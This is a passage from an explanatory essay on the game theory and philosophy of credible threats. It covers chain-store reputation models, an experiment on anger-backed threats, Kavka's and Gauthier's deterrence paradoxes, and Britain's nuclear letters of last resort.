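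Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had copies of secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. After he quarrelled with the French ambassador, his superior told him to resign and come home. He threatened to reveal the letters unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. Since revealing them might have made him the most despised traitor in both countries, the court didn't take him seriously. He then published a pamphlet containing small extracts and vague hints, any of which could have prompted the English to try to steal the rest. The king let him stay and paid him an allowance.

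D'Eon's limited stock of secrets would have been a weakness if the leaks' only effect had been to harm the king directly. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer who can inflict harm only a fixed number of times cannot extract anything in a subgame perfect equilibrium. He gains nothing by inflicting the last harm, because he has nothing left to threaten with afterwards. The target therefore ignores the last threat, which makes the one before it pointless too, and so on back to the first. An aggressor that stages risky incidents does not face this problem, because it can always stage another if war has not broken out.

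### The chain store

A threatener who faces many targets in turn may want to punish one so that the others will see. In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten examined this motive by imagining a chain store with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or fight by cutting prices until both lose money. Every firm sees what happened in the earlier towns.

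The payoffs below fit the version of the game in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). Economists call the local firms entrants and the chain the incumbent.

| | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 1 | 0 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

The incumbent is the threatener here, and an entrant complies by staying out, so B is 2 and k is 1.

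With only one town, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares the market, because fighting would make the incumbent worse off. In a second equilibrium, the entrant stays out because it expects a fight, so the incumbent never has to decide whether to fight. Kreps and Wilson consider this equilibrium implausible because the entrant expects the incumbent to respond irrationally to entry.

Selten showed that with 20 towns, by the logic of the game, every firm enters and the incumbent never fights. He found this counterintuitive, since one would expect the incumbent to fight early entrants to deter the rest. In the twentieth town, the incumbent has no later entrants to deter, so it will share, and the last entrant will therefore enter. Nothing that happens in the nineteenth town can change this, so the incumbent has no reason to fight there either, and the nineteenth entrant enters as well.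 The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that, on this argument, the next entrant would expect the incumbent to share even if it had fought every previous one. The entrants are so certain of the incumbent's motives that they learn nothing from its behaviour. Milgrom and Roberts also note that the argument depends on there being a last town. If there were always more entrants to come, the incumbent could credibly threaten to fight in one equilibrium, although there would be many others.

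### Entrants who suspect a tough incumbent

Kreps and Wilson drop the assumption that entrants know the incumbent's payoffs. An incumbent may prefer to fight because its costs are unusually low or because its owner enjoys fighting. Suppose one incumbent in ten is tough, meaning it would rather fight than share in any town, and the other nine are ordinary, with the payoffs in the table. The entrants know these proportions but can't tell which kind they face.

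In a single town, the entrant would still enter, because it would have a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. It would stay out only if the chance of a fight were above 50%.

With 20 towns, however, the same one-in-ten chance keeps entrants out of the first 17. If the first firm entered and the incumbent shared the market, everyone would know that the incumbent was ordinary, and the other 19 firms would enter too. If an ordinary incumbent fought instead, it would lose 1, but the later firms would still not know which kind it was. Of these, 16 would then stay out, which is worth 32 to the incumbent. The first firm therefore expects either kind of incumbent to fight, and stays out.

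An ordinary incumbent has less to protect when few towns are left. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, with these payoffs, an entrant stays out if it thinks the chance that the incumbent is tough is above (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. The threshold is 6.25 per cent with four towns left and 12.5 per cent with three. Entrants initially put the chance at 10 per cent, so the first entry comes in the eighteenth town, when three are left.

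An ordinary incumbent fights there one time in three, while a tough one always fights. The total chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is low enough to make entry worthwhile. If there is a fight, the next firm uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate that the incumbent is tough:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25.

When the estimate is 25 per cent, the nineteenth firm is indifferent between entering and staying out, and in equilibrium it stays out half the time. A fight in the nineteenth town would raise the estimate again, to 50 per cent. If the incumbent shares even once, the estimate drops to zero and stays there.

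An ordinary incumbent earns 34 on average in this equilibrium, all of it from the first 17 towns, and rarely has to fight. It would earn nothing if the entrants knew it was ordinary.

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusion independently. In their model the incumbent loses money whenever it fights, but entrants allow for a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another small chance that it always shares. As both chances shrink towards zero, so does the probability that an incumbent ends up fighting, but the probability that it deters entrants does not. A reputation is worth more when more entrants are still to come and when the incumbent cares more about future profits.

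They cite as a possible real case the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee into parts of the eastern United States where Maxwell House was already sold. They think these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. They also mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but say it is difficult to tell whether the companies meant to deter others.

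### An incumbent that chooses whether to commit

These models take the tough incumbents as given. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that an incumbent might be tough because it had committed to fight, for example by building extra capacity. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, ask whether a rational incumbent would choose such a commitment if entrants could not see it clearly.

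In their game, a small proportion of incumbents can bind themselves, for instance by hiring managers on contracts that reward them for fighting. Before the first entrant moves, each of these incumbents chooses a complete plan that fixes whether it will fight or share in each town, and it can't depart from the plan afterwards. The rest decide in each town as they go. The proportion that can commit is too small to deter an entrant in a single town. In the example above, that means below one half, and we again assume one in ten.

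Adolph and Wolfstetter begin with commitments that entrants cannot see at all, and find that no incumbent would commit to fight in any town. They start the proof by assuming that the incumbent's plan includes some fights, then consider the last one, say in the twelfth town.

All the firms after the twelfth will enter, because neither kind of incumbent will fight them. An uncommitted incumbent therefore gains nothing by fighting in the twelfth town, and shares the market instead. A committed incumbent would plan to fight there only if it were sure that the twelfth firm would stay out. Otherwise it could save the expense by dropping the fight from its plan, and no firm would act differently, because none can see the plan.

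In the first eleven towns, an uncommitted incumbent would copy the committed one exactly to keep the twelfth firm out. The twelfth firm therefore learns nothing from those towns. It still believes the chance of a fight is only one in ten, so it enters. The committed incumbent should then have left the fight with the twelfth firm out of its plan. The same reasoning rules out a last fight in any other town, so the plan contains no fights. Every firm enters and the incumbent always shares, as in Selten's original game.

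Adolph and Wolfstetter then add a public signal of the plan, with a small chance of error. Bagwell's theorem suggests that entrants who are already certain of a committed incumbent's plan will dismiss any signal that contradicts it. But here entrants could still use the signal to learn whether the incumbent is committed, if uncommitted incumbents announced different plans. Uncommitted incumbents prevent this by announcing the same plan as committed ones, and they lose nothing by doing so because they don't have to follow it. The outcome is the same as with no signal, and the commitment has no value. With one incumbent in ten able to commit and the payoffs above, the proof of this result holds for any chance of error below 10 per cent.

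The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that an incumbent cannot commit to a plan that leaves some fights to chance. Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge that allowing such plans might produce several equilibria, including one in which commitment keeps its value. The second is that an entrant who sees the incumbent depart from the expected plan, for example by fighting unexpectedly, becomes certain that the incumbent is uncommitted and will decide for itself in each town. In practice, the entrant might instead suspect that the owner enjoys fighting. If even a few such owners exist, and entrants know it, reputation can work again as it does in Kreps and Wilson's model.

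### Who gains from a known frequency of tough incumbents

The first entrant has not seen the incumbent do anything. If it also cannot see commitments, it can respond only to how common tough incumbents are. In the 20-town example, even a very small share of tough incumbents has a large effect.

| Known proportion of tough incumbents | Towns that every entrant avoids | What an ordinary incumbent earns |
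|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 22 |
| 1% | 14 | 28 |
| 10% | 17 | 34 |
| 30% | 19 | 38 |
| 60% | 20 | 40 |

The main beneficiaries are the ordinary incumbents, which have not committed to anything.

Now suppose one ordinary incumbent secretly binds itself to fight in every town. The entrants still put the chance of a tough incumbent at 10 per cent, so they avoid the first 17 towns as before. In the eighteenth, the incumbent has to fight an entrant that it might otherwise have accommodated. Some later firms may stay out as a result, but not enough to make up for the loss from fighting. Over the last three towns combined, the incumbent loses 0.75 on average, whereas it would have broken even without the commitment, so its average total earnings fall from 34 to 33.25.

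If the entrants could see the commitment perfectly, all 20 would stay out and the incumbent would earn 40, which is 6 more than it would earn without committing. Committing secretly reduces its earnings by 0.75.

The incumbent is unlikely to benefit by making tough incumbents more common. If a hundred of a thousand incumbents are already tough, one more raises the proportion only from 10 to 10.1 per cent. Entrants would not avoid an eighteenth town until the proportion passed 12.5 per cent, and they would have to know that it had risen. Even if one more commitment did raise it past that level, the other incumbents would share the benefit without contributing to it. An association of all the incumbents could profit by paying some members to commit and publishing the number, but no member would commit secretly on its own.

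Adolph and Wolfstetter's result therefore undermines the idea that commitments explain reputations. If every tough incumbent is tough only because it chose to commit to fighting, and entrants cannot see that choice, each tough incumbent does better by dropping its commitment. The proportion of tough incumbents then falls to zero, and the ordinary ones lose their 34 as well. For the proportion to stay above zero, some incumbents must be tough for another reason, such as low costs or a quarrelsome owner.

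Later entrants have more information because they can see the earlier fights. A fight in the eighteenth town raises the next firm's estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, whether the incumbent had secretly committed to it or decided on it at the time. An incumbent that wants to influence later entrants can therefore decide in each town whether fighting is worthwhile, and a secret commitment would add only fights that it would rather avoid.

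### Threats backed by anger

People may be tough in this sense without having chosen to be. *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019) models players who become angry when they get less than they expected and will then give up money to hurt someone else. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019) applies this idea to threats and tests it in an experiment, which *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) analyses further.

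The experiment uses a game like the one the chain store plays in a single town. The first player can share, which ends the game, or grab. If he grabs, the second player can accept the smaller amount left to her, or punish him by reducing both payoffs to zero. In one version, sharing gives the first player 7 dollars and the second 13. If he grabs and she accepts, he gets 17 and she gets 3. The second player is the threatener. She gets 10 dollars more if he shares than if he grabs and she accepts, and she loses 3 dollars by punishing a grab instead of accepting it.

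If both players care only about money, she will accept the 3 dollars, so he will grab. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, her reaction depends on what she expected. If she expected 13 dollars and can now get at most 3, her frustration is 10. She then counts each dollar he receives as a loss to her, equal to her frustration times θ, which measures how prone she is to anger. Accepting gives him 17 dollars, so it is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to her. Punishing is worth nothing, so she punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she expected him to grab, she isn't frustrated and accepts.

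The game therefore has two equilibria if she is prone enough to anger. In one, she expects him to share and would punish him if he didn't, so he shares. In the other, she expects him to grab, and he does. A threat can move the players from the second to the first. If he believes it, and she believes that he does, she will expect 13 dollars and be angry enough to punish him if he grabs, which makes the threat credible.

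Dufwenberg and colleagues recruited 294 participants for 16 sessions at Virginia Tech. Each participant kept the same role for 20 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner in each round. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first player any message of up to 140 characters that did not identify her. The amount she would lose by punishing varied from $1 to $5 across versions, but she always gained $10 if the first player shared.

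| Cost of punishing | First player shared, no messages | First player shared, messages | Grabs punished, no messages | Grabs punished, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 68% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| $2 | 65% | 75% | 48% | 50% |
| $3 | 35% | 63% | 38% | 31% |
| $4 | 14% | 35% | 23% | 24% |
| $5 | 8% | 25% | 8% | 20% |

Even without messages, first players shared more often when punishing cost less, so they seem to have judged for themselves how likely punishment was. Messages raised the rate of sharing at every cost of punishment. Over all the games, including a longer version in which the first player had to grab twice, messages raised the rate from 41 to 58 per cent.

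About 54 per cent of the messages contained a threat. In the shorter game, first players who received a threat shared 66 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent of those who received a message without one. When first players grabbed, second players who had made a threat punished them 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had not. In the longer game, where the message came after the first grab, first players who received a message without a threat became less inclined to share. They seem to have taken the lack of a threat to mean that they could safely grab again.

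A threat was therefore an informative signal, although nothing bound the person who made it. But first players trusted threats too much. In the shorter game, messages raised their average estimate of the chance of punishment from 41 to 60 per cent, while second players' stated plans to punish rose only from 38 to 45 per cent. More than half of the threats that failed to deter a grab were bluffs. In the version where punishing cost 3 dollars, sharing was the better choice for a first player only if the expected chance of punishment was at least 59 per cent. Second players who could send messages punished only 31 per cent of grabs in that version, though the first players who grabbed may have been those who had received less convincing threats.

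It is less clear that anger explains the results. People who sent threats may have been more vindictive to begin with, and those who told the experimenters they were willing to punish unfair offers did send more threats. Dufwenberg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each participant's choices across rounds, and found that the same person was more likely to punish after making a threat. Second players who had mostly sent threats also reported more anger at being ignored, but the difference was small, and they reported it only after the last round. A person might also carry out a threat because she dislikes going back on her word.

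In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson explain behaviour in an earlier experiment with a model that combines a desire for consistency and a concern for fairness. They found promises more credible than threats. In their model, this is because a fair-minded person is happy to keep a promise to behave fairly but reluctant to carry out a punishment. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether people carry out threats. According to Dufwenberg and colleagues, participants made only nine threats, had a chance to carry out five of them, and carried out one.

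If the anger model is right, a second player who knows that her written threat never arrived will be no more willing to punish the first player for grabbing than if she had written nothing. The undelivered threat gives her no new reason to expect him to share, so she will be no more frustrated when he grabs.

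## A nuclear power that intends to retaliate

Unlike a person who punishes in anger, a government that threatens nuclear retaliation may expect not to want to retaliate once an attack has happened. According to Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, strategists began to argue in the 1950s that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and so irrational, but that a serious threat to retaliate could still be rational.

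Schelling's threateners bind themselves with something outside their own minds, such as a bet or an angry union membership. Philosophers have asked whether a threatener without such a device could simply decide to punish. Its only commitment would then be an intention, which is harder for a target to observe than a contract.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978, later revised for his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The threat will very likely work if the nation intends to carry it out, but if the nation is bluffing, its enemy will probably find out through leaks or spies. The nation also knows that retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough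 fallout to destroy humanity.

Kavka argues that the nation should form the intention, because doing so will probably prevent an enormous injustice and carries only a small risk of leading to a massacre. But if the attack came anyway, the nation should not retaliate. It can therefore be right to intend something it would be wrong to do.

This conflicts with what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to form an intention to do what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since we think no better of a would-be murderer if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can strike. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Anthony Kenny argues that a devastated country would have no reason to strike back, not even a self-interested one, and he rejects both the intention to retaliate and the act.

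Kavka replies that the principle overlooks the effects an intention can have on other people. The would-be murderer's intention matters mainly because it leads to murder, while the nation's matters mainly because it influences the enemy. If the nation's intention deters the attack, the retaliation never happens. Its leaders may have no desire to retaliate, only a desire to prevent the attack.

The leaders of a nuclear power may nevertheless be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Rational and good leaders know they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and a rational person can't intend to do something she believes she will have conclusive reasons not to do. A vengeful leader would not have this difficulty. Kavka concludes that in some situations good people can't do the right thing but worse people can.

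### The toxin puzzle

Kavka isolated this difficulty in a puzzle he published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars at midnight tonight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at judging intentions, and whether you then drink the toxin will not affect the payment.

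By eight o'clock you will either have the million or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can foresee this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka thinks a rational person cannot. The puzzle involves no enemy and no innocent victims, so it tests only whether someone can form an intention for the benefit of having it.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends drinking the toxin. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of your intention if you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Most people would put up with this for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that if it is rational to accept the toxin and a wretched night, it must be rational to accept the toxin alone by deciding to drink it.

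Someone who sides with Kavka can agree that deciding would be better than the couch, if you could do it. But unlike the straps, a decision still leaves you a choice tomorrow. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) makes a similar point about a pill that changes how one behaves. Taking the pill might be rational, but that would not show that the actions it caused were rational.

The puzzle also gives an idea of how well the billionaire has to judge intentions. Suppose you would pay 5,000 dollars to avoid the illness, and let p and q be the probabilities that he pays you if you do and do not intend to drink. If you always do what you intend, the intention is worth having only if

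(p − q) × 1,000,000 > 5,000.

A gap of just over half a percentage point would be enough. But if he could not judge your intentions at all, the gap would be zero, and you would make yourself ill for nothing.

### Gauthier's condition

A decade earlier, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier had argued that it can be rational both to adopt a policy of nuclear retaliation and to carry it out. He began with the condition, which Finkelstein restates, that adopting the policy is rational only if it reduces the probability of an attack by at least a certain proportion. If an attack were otherwise certain, that proportion would be the chance of deterring it at which the nation is indifferent between making the threat and not making it.

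The enemy complies by not attacking, so the probability of an attack is 1 − p with the policy and 1 − q without it. B is what the nation gains if there is no attack, compared with suffering one and not retaliating. k is the further loss from retaliating. Gauthier's condition then becomes

(p − q) / (1 − q) > k / (B + k).

This is the inequality that applies to any threatener, p − q > (1 − q)k / (B + k), with both sides divided by 1 − q.

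Suppose B and k are both 100, so the policy must prevent more than half of the attacks that would otherwise occur. Suppose also that it lowers the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Then q is 0.90, p is 0.99 and the policy prevents nine attacks in ten. The nation's payoff is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98 with the policy, compared with 90 without it.

The condition depends on the proportion of attacks prevented, so a policy can satisfy it even if attacks are rare. Reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent would be enough, even though p would exceed q by only 0.6 percentage points. But the required proportion rises with the harm that retaliation would do. If k were 1,900, the policy would have to prevent more than 95 per cent of attacks, and one that prevented 90 per cent would leave the nation worse off on average.

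### From the intention to the act

Gauthier also claimed, more controversially, that if it is rational to adopt the policy, it is rational to retaliate when the policy fails. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument as follows. It is rational to do whatever best serves one's aims, and intending to retaliate does this when Gauthier's condition holds. But nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliating must also be rational.

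MacIntosh points out that anyone who argues this way seems to infer that something is true because it would be useful if it were. Someone who accepts that a rational intention requires a rational act could instead reason that, because retaliating would be pointless, the nation can't rationally intend it, however useful the intention would be.

Gauthier answers that an agent should choose the disposition that best serves her aims and then act on it, rather than judge each action by its own results. On his view, her actions are rational because the disposition is, provided she allowed for her circumstances when she adopted it. She knew that the threat might fail, so its failure does not release her from carrying it out. If she instead chose the best action at every moment, nobody would fear her threats, and she would do worse by her own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly judge an agent's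 choice in Newcomb's problem by the rule that produces it.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agrees with most of this but rejects Gauthier's claim that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis treats forming the intention and retaliating later as separate actions and judges each on its own merits. In his view, the nation should form the intention but should not retaliate, even though forming the intention may cause it to retaliate.

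Lewis judges the people involved the same way. An officer who sincerely intends to retaliate may be protecting his country in the best way available while standing ready to commit a massacre. Lewis thinks we can admire him for protecting his country and condemn him for his readiness to massacre, without an overall verdict.

Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports, accepts that an action is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, but still concludes that the nation should not retaliate. The disposition to retaliate is best only until an attack happens, and a rational agent would then switch to the disposition not to retaliate, which has become the best one. Gauthier could reply that an agent benefits from being someone who does not reconsider, because only such a person can deter anybody. But that benefit also disappears once deterrence has failed.

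MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change what she wants. If she would be safer wanting to retaliate, it is rational for her to acquire that preference. Retaliating would then serve her preferences, and k would be zero or negative. Lewis considers a version of this and objects that a new desire for revenge might conflict with everything else she cared about, in which case acting on it would satisfy that desire without serving her desires as a whole.

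The dispute matters to an enemy trying to predict what the nation will do. If Lewis is right, a rational nation would have good reason to abandon its intention as soon as the attack was over. The enemy would therefore need evidence that the intention existed and that it would survive the attack.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier gives up his claim that a failed threat is rational to carry out merely because it was rational to make. He compares two agreements between farmers. In one, a farmer whose crops ripen first promises to help his neighbour later if she helps him now. Once she has helped, keeping the promise only takes up his time. But even if he keeps it, he is better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone.

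In the other, two farmers maintain a lane together. One threatens to let it fall into disrepair if her neighbour stops helping, although she would rather maintain it alone than have no lane. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she loses the lane, whereas if she had never made the threat, she would at worst be maintaining it alone.

Gauthier now thinks that a rational agent carries out a commitment only if she expects to end up better off than if she had never made one. Keeping the farmer's promise passes this test, and so does drinking the toxin, because being ill with a million dollars is better than being well without it. Carrying out a failed threat normally does not pass.

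His reason is that a failed threat gives the agent new information. On his earlier account, she would check that her calculation was reasonable given what she knew when she made it, and then retaliate. But she has since learned that making the threat was not to her advantage. If she retaliated anyway, she would be ignoring information that bears directly on her aims. The farmer who has received help learns no such thing, because his promise worked.

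On deterrence, Gauthier accepts that a rational agent cannot sincerely make a threat if she foresees that she would have no reason to carry it out. She therefore cannot make some threats from which she would expect to benefit.

Gauthier tries to show that carrying out some threats can be rational by treating them as parts of a wider policy. Suppose a firm threatens ten rivals with a price war. Nine back down, which is worth 10 each to the firm, and the price war with the tenth costs it 40. The firm is still 50 better off than it would be without the policy, so it can rationally carry out the threat against the tenth rival. But the policy could not include what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would outweigh all the benefits the policy had brought or could be expected to bring. An all-out nuclear threat seems to be of this kind.

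According to Finkelstein, Gauthier later abandoned the appeal to policies too. Joe Mintoff had objected that the first threat might fail before the policy had produced any benefits, and that an agent who foresaw this would have no reason to adopt the policy.

### When a threat could justify carrying it out

Finkelstein thinks Gauthier was wrong to treat threats and promises differently. She changes the toxin puzzle so that the billionaire offers you only a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million dollars if you intend to drink something that causes a headache. You accept, and at midnight you learn you have lost. In the original puzzle, nothing you did in the morning could affect the money, and Gauthier thought you should drink anyway. Finkelstein argues that losing the gamble should make no difference, because you agreed to drink in return for a chance of winning, and you received that chance.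 A threat is also a gamble, which the threatener takes in return for a greater chance of compliance.

On this view, a threatener should compare the value of that greater chance with the full cost of punishing, because she has to be willing to punish after she knows that the threat has failed. The condition becomes

(p − q)B > k,

whereas Gauthier's original condition multiplies k by 1 − p, the chance that the threat fails.

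In Finkelstein's example, Abigail and Burt have had an affair, and she threatens to tell his wife about it if he applies for a job. It is worth 1,000 dollars to Abigail that he not apply, and telling his wife would cost her 300. The threat raises the chance that he doesn't apply from 20 to 40 per cent, an expected gain of 200 dollars. The expected cost of carrying it out is 0.6 × 300 = 180 dollars, which is less than the gain, so the threat meets Gauthier's condition. It fails Finkelstein's because the gain is less than the full 300 dollars that telling his wife would cost.

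The nuclear policy that prevents nine attacks in ten fails Finkelstein's condition by much more. It raises the chance of avoiding an attack by 9 percentage points, which is worth 9. The expected cost of retaliating is only 1, but the full cost is 100. Finkelstein suggests that her condition explains why many people think it irrational to make credible threats of nuclear retaliation.

It is debatable whether a chance that came to nothing is a benefit. Finkelstein notes that some courts have compensated patients whose doctors negligently deprived them of a chance of recovery. But even if the chance was valuable, the threatener has already had it, and punishing will not bring it back. The same is true of the help the first farmer received. Finkelstein acknowledges that a reader who finds it irrational to pay for a lost gamble might conclude that Gauthier was wrong about promises too.

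She developed the condition to help answer the legal question of whether a justified threat can make an otherwise unjustified act of violence permissible. Larry Alexander had argued that if we may threaten someone to prevent a wrongful act, we may set up a machine to carry out the threat, and may therefore carry it out ourselves. This argument would permit a town to machine-gun trespassers on the courthouse lawn as long as it had warned them.

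Finkelstein would instead weigh the moral benefit of a greater chance of deterrence against the full moral harm of the violence. Deterring trespassers is not important enough to justify shooting them, but deterring a dangerous suspect from fleeing the police might be, though only if the officer warns him first. Without the warning, the threat could not have made him more likely to stop, so deterrence could not help justify shooting him.

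### How much the enemy must be able to see

These arguments mostly concern agents who are at least partly transparent, meaning that others can tell what they intend. Gauthier's farmers are bad liars whose neighbours are good judges of sincerity. Finkelstein assumes that nobody can bluff successfully. Kavka accepts that bluffing is usually a promising option, so real cases like that of his hypothetical nation should be rare. But he thinks others may detect a bluff if the defender lies badly, decides as a group or faces a shrewd enemy that knows it well.

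The enemy hears the threat whether or not the nation means it, so q should be the chance that the enemy complies when the nation is bluffing. Suppose B and k are again 100. With probability t, the enemy discovers whether the threat is sincere, and then attacks 1 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent if it is not. Otherwise, it attacks 4 per cent of the time in both cases. The gap between p and q is then 0.09t.

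| Transparency, t | Attacks if sincere | Attacks if bluffing | Attacks that sincerity prevents | Payoff if sincere | Payoff if bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 90% | 98 | 90 |
| 1/2 | 2.5% | 7% | 64% | 95 | 93 |
| 1/3 | 3% | 6% | 50% | 94 | 94 |
| 1/10 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 20% | 92.6 | 95.4 |
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 0% | 92 | 96 |

The intention is worth forming only if the enemy has more than a one-in-three chance of discovering it. If k, the cost of retaliating, were 400 instead of 100, the chance would have to be above 76 per cent. If the enemy has no chance of discovering the intention, the nation loses 4 by being sincere, which is the 4 per cent chance of an attack multiplied by the retaliation cost of 100.

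The enemy may also work out that a rational nation would never form an intention that nobody could detect. The enemy would then assume that every such threat was a bluff and attack 10 per cent of the time. The nation's payoff would fall to 90 if it was bluffing and 80 if it was sincere, so sincerity would be an even greater disadvantage.

The case for carrying out the threat also disappears. In Gauthier's original argument, retaliating is rational because forming the intention was, but an intention the enemy cannot detect fails his condition. Finkelstein's condition is not met either, because the intention brings no greater chance of deterrence to justify retaliating. Kavka's moral defence relied on the intention's effect on the enemy, and without that effect only the risk of a massacre would remain.

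Partial transparency leads to a stranger result. Suppose t is one half and the nation sincerely intends to retaliate. The enemy attacks, and captured documents show that it never learned whether the threat was sincere. Under Gauthier's original argument, the nation should still retaliate, because it allowed for this possibility when it formed the intention. His early theory can therefore support punishing an enemy that did not detect the commitment, provided the nation had good reason beforehand to think the enemy might detect it. Under his later test, the nation should not retaliate, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had only bluffed.

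Lewis doubted that the nuclear powers of his day needed to be transparent. The Soviet Union could not know exactly what the United States intended, or whether American leaders would do worse in anger than they had planned. An unclassified article by a scholar in Canberra had described the options for massive attacks in American war plans. Lewis thought these plans would frighten an enemy even if nobody intended to use them. They would have existed with or without a sincere intention to use them, so they were not evidence of one.

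Lewis also denied that a commander could ever know that retaliation was pointless. After a large attack, the commander would have little idea how much of the country survived, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. The commander could sincerely intend to wait until then and strike back only if it seemed right, and Lewis thought even that possibility would be frightening enough to deter an attack.

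## Retaliation orders kept secret from the enemy

Lewis imagined a commander who survives an attack and then decides how to respond. A surprise attack might kill everyone with the authority to decide, and at least two nuclear powers have prepared for that. In Britain, each new prime minister writes orders for the submarine commanders in a letter that nobody else reads. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit the launch order, and the outside world did not know about it for years.

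### The letters of last resort

Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and has kept at least one submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Only the prime minister can order a launch, although in a crisis he or she may nominate deputies to take over that power if the prime minister dies. Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, explains what happens if an attack kills the deputies too, or destroys the means of sending an order. Gower is a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command and control.

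Shortly after taking office, the prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one to each submarine's commander, with a final instruction in case of a nuclear attack. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), published when Andy Burnham became prime minister, reports that each letter is kept in what a former commander called a safe within a safe. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the old letters unopened.

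No government has published the choices. Forces News lists four: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command. Il Post mentions Canada instead of Australia, and Sceptical Scot's *Labour’s long addiction to nuclear weapons* (2024) lists no order forbidding retaliation.

Accounts also differ on how much help the prime minister gets. According to Il Post, the Chief of the Defence Staff and other officers bring draft letters, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for the unused ones. Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne* says that the prime minister writes alone after a briefing. Sengupta, in *Gavin Williamson tours top secret nuclear base hours before being sacked*, describes Theresa May writing behind locked doors and shredding her notes and drafts before handing over the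 sealed envelopes. The difference matters because a spy could learn something from an officer who had seen which draft the prime minister chose.

A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks. He can't ask London what has happened, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. According to a 1983 Cabinet Office brief, one condition for starting the procedure was four hours without any naval communications from Britain. For decades another test was whether the crew could pick up BBC Radio 4. The station stopped broadcasting on long wave in June 2026, and Il Post reports that crews now rely on other signals, including those from satellites.

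### An order the enemy never reads

Suppose one prime minister's secret letter orders retaliation and the next one's forbids it. The same submarines go on patrol under the same declared policy, and an enemy has no more reason to fear the first letter than the second, so p = q for the individual letter. Because the order to retaliate prevents no attacks, it fails Gauthier's condition whenever retaliating has any cost. That cost includes any value the prime minister places on the lives retaliation would take.

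Gower seems to accept that the wording of the letters makes no difference to deterrence. He writes that an enemy cannot rule out an order to retaliate, "whatever the PM has written". He claims that the practice of writing the letters deters, because it removes an enemy's option of escaping retaliation by destroying the government.

Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy would gain 20 by destroying the British government and lose 100 if a submarine retaliated. It will hold back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 20 per cent. If it believed that a commander without a signal from London could do nothing, it would put the chance at zero. Once it knows that the commander has a letter, its estimate depends on how many prime ministers it thinks would order retaliation, not on what the current one wrote.

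The enemy has to know that the letters exist. Gower says that the arrangement dates from Britain's first missile submarines in the 1960s, and that the government made it formally public only in 2008, when it cooperated with the BBC radio documentary *The Human Button*. The historian Peter Hennessy had already described the Radio 4 test in 2001. Before then, an enemy without good spies could only have guessed that the submarines carried such orders.

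An enemy can find out about the submarines much more easily than about the orders they carry. Nobody is likely to detect a submarine on patrol, but people can see it leave port. In October 2026, Antena 3's *Trei dintre cele patru submarine britanice care asigură descurajarea nucleară* reported that three of the four were at sea together for the first time in more than five years, though naval sources denied that this was meant as a message. Gower also says that the missiles have no locks that need a code from London, and he infers from the last-resort policy that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. An enemy therefore has good evidence that a crew could retaliate, but much weaker evidence that it would.

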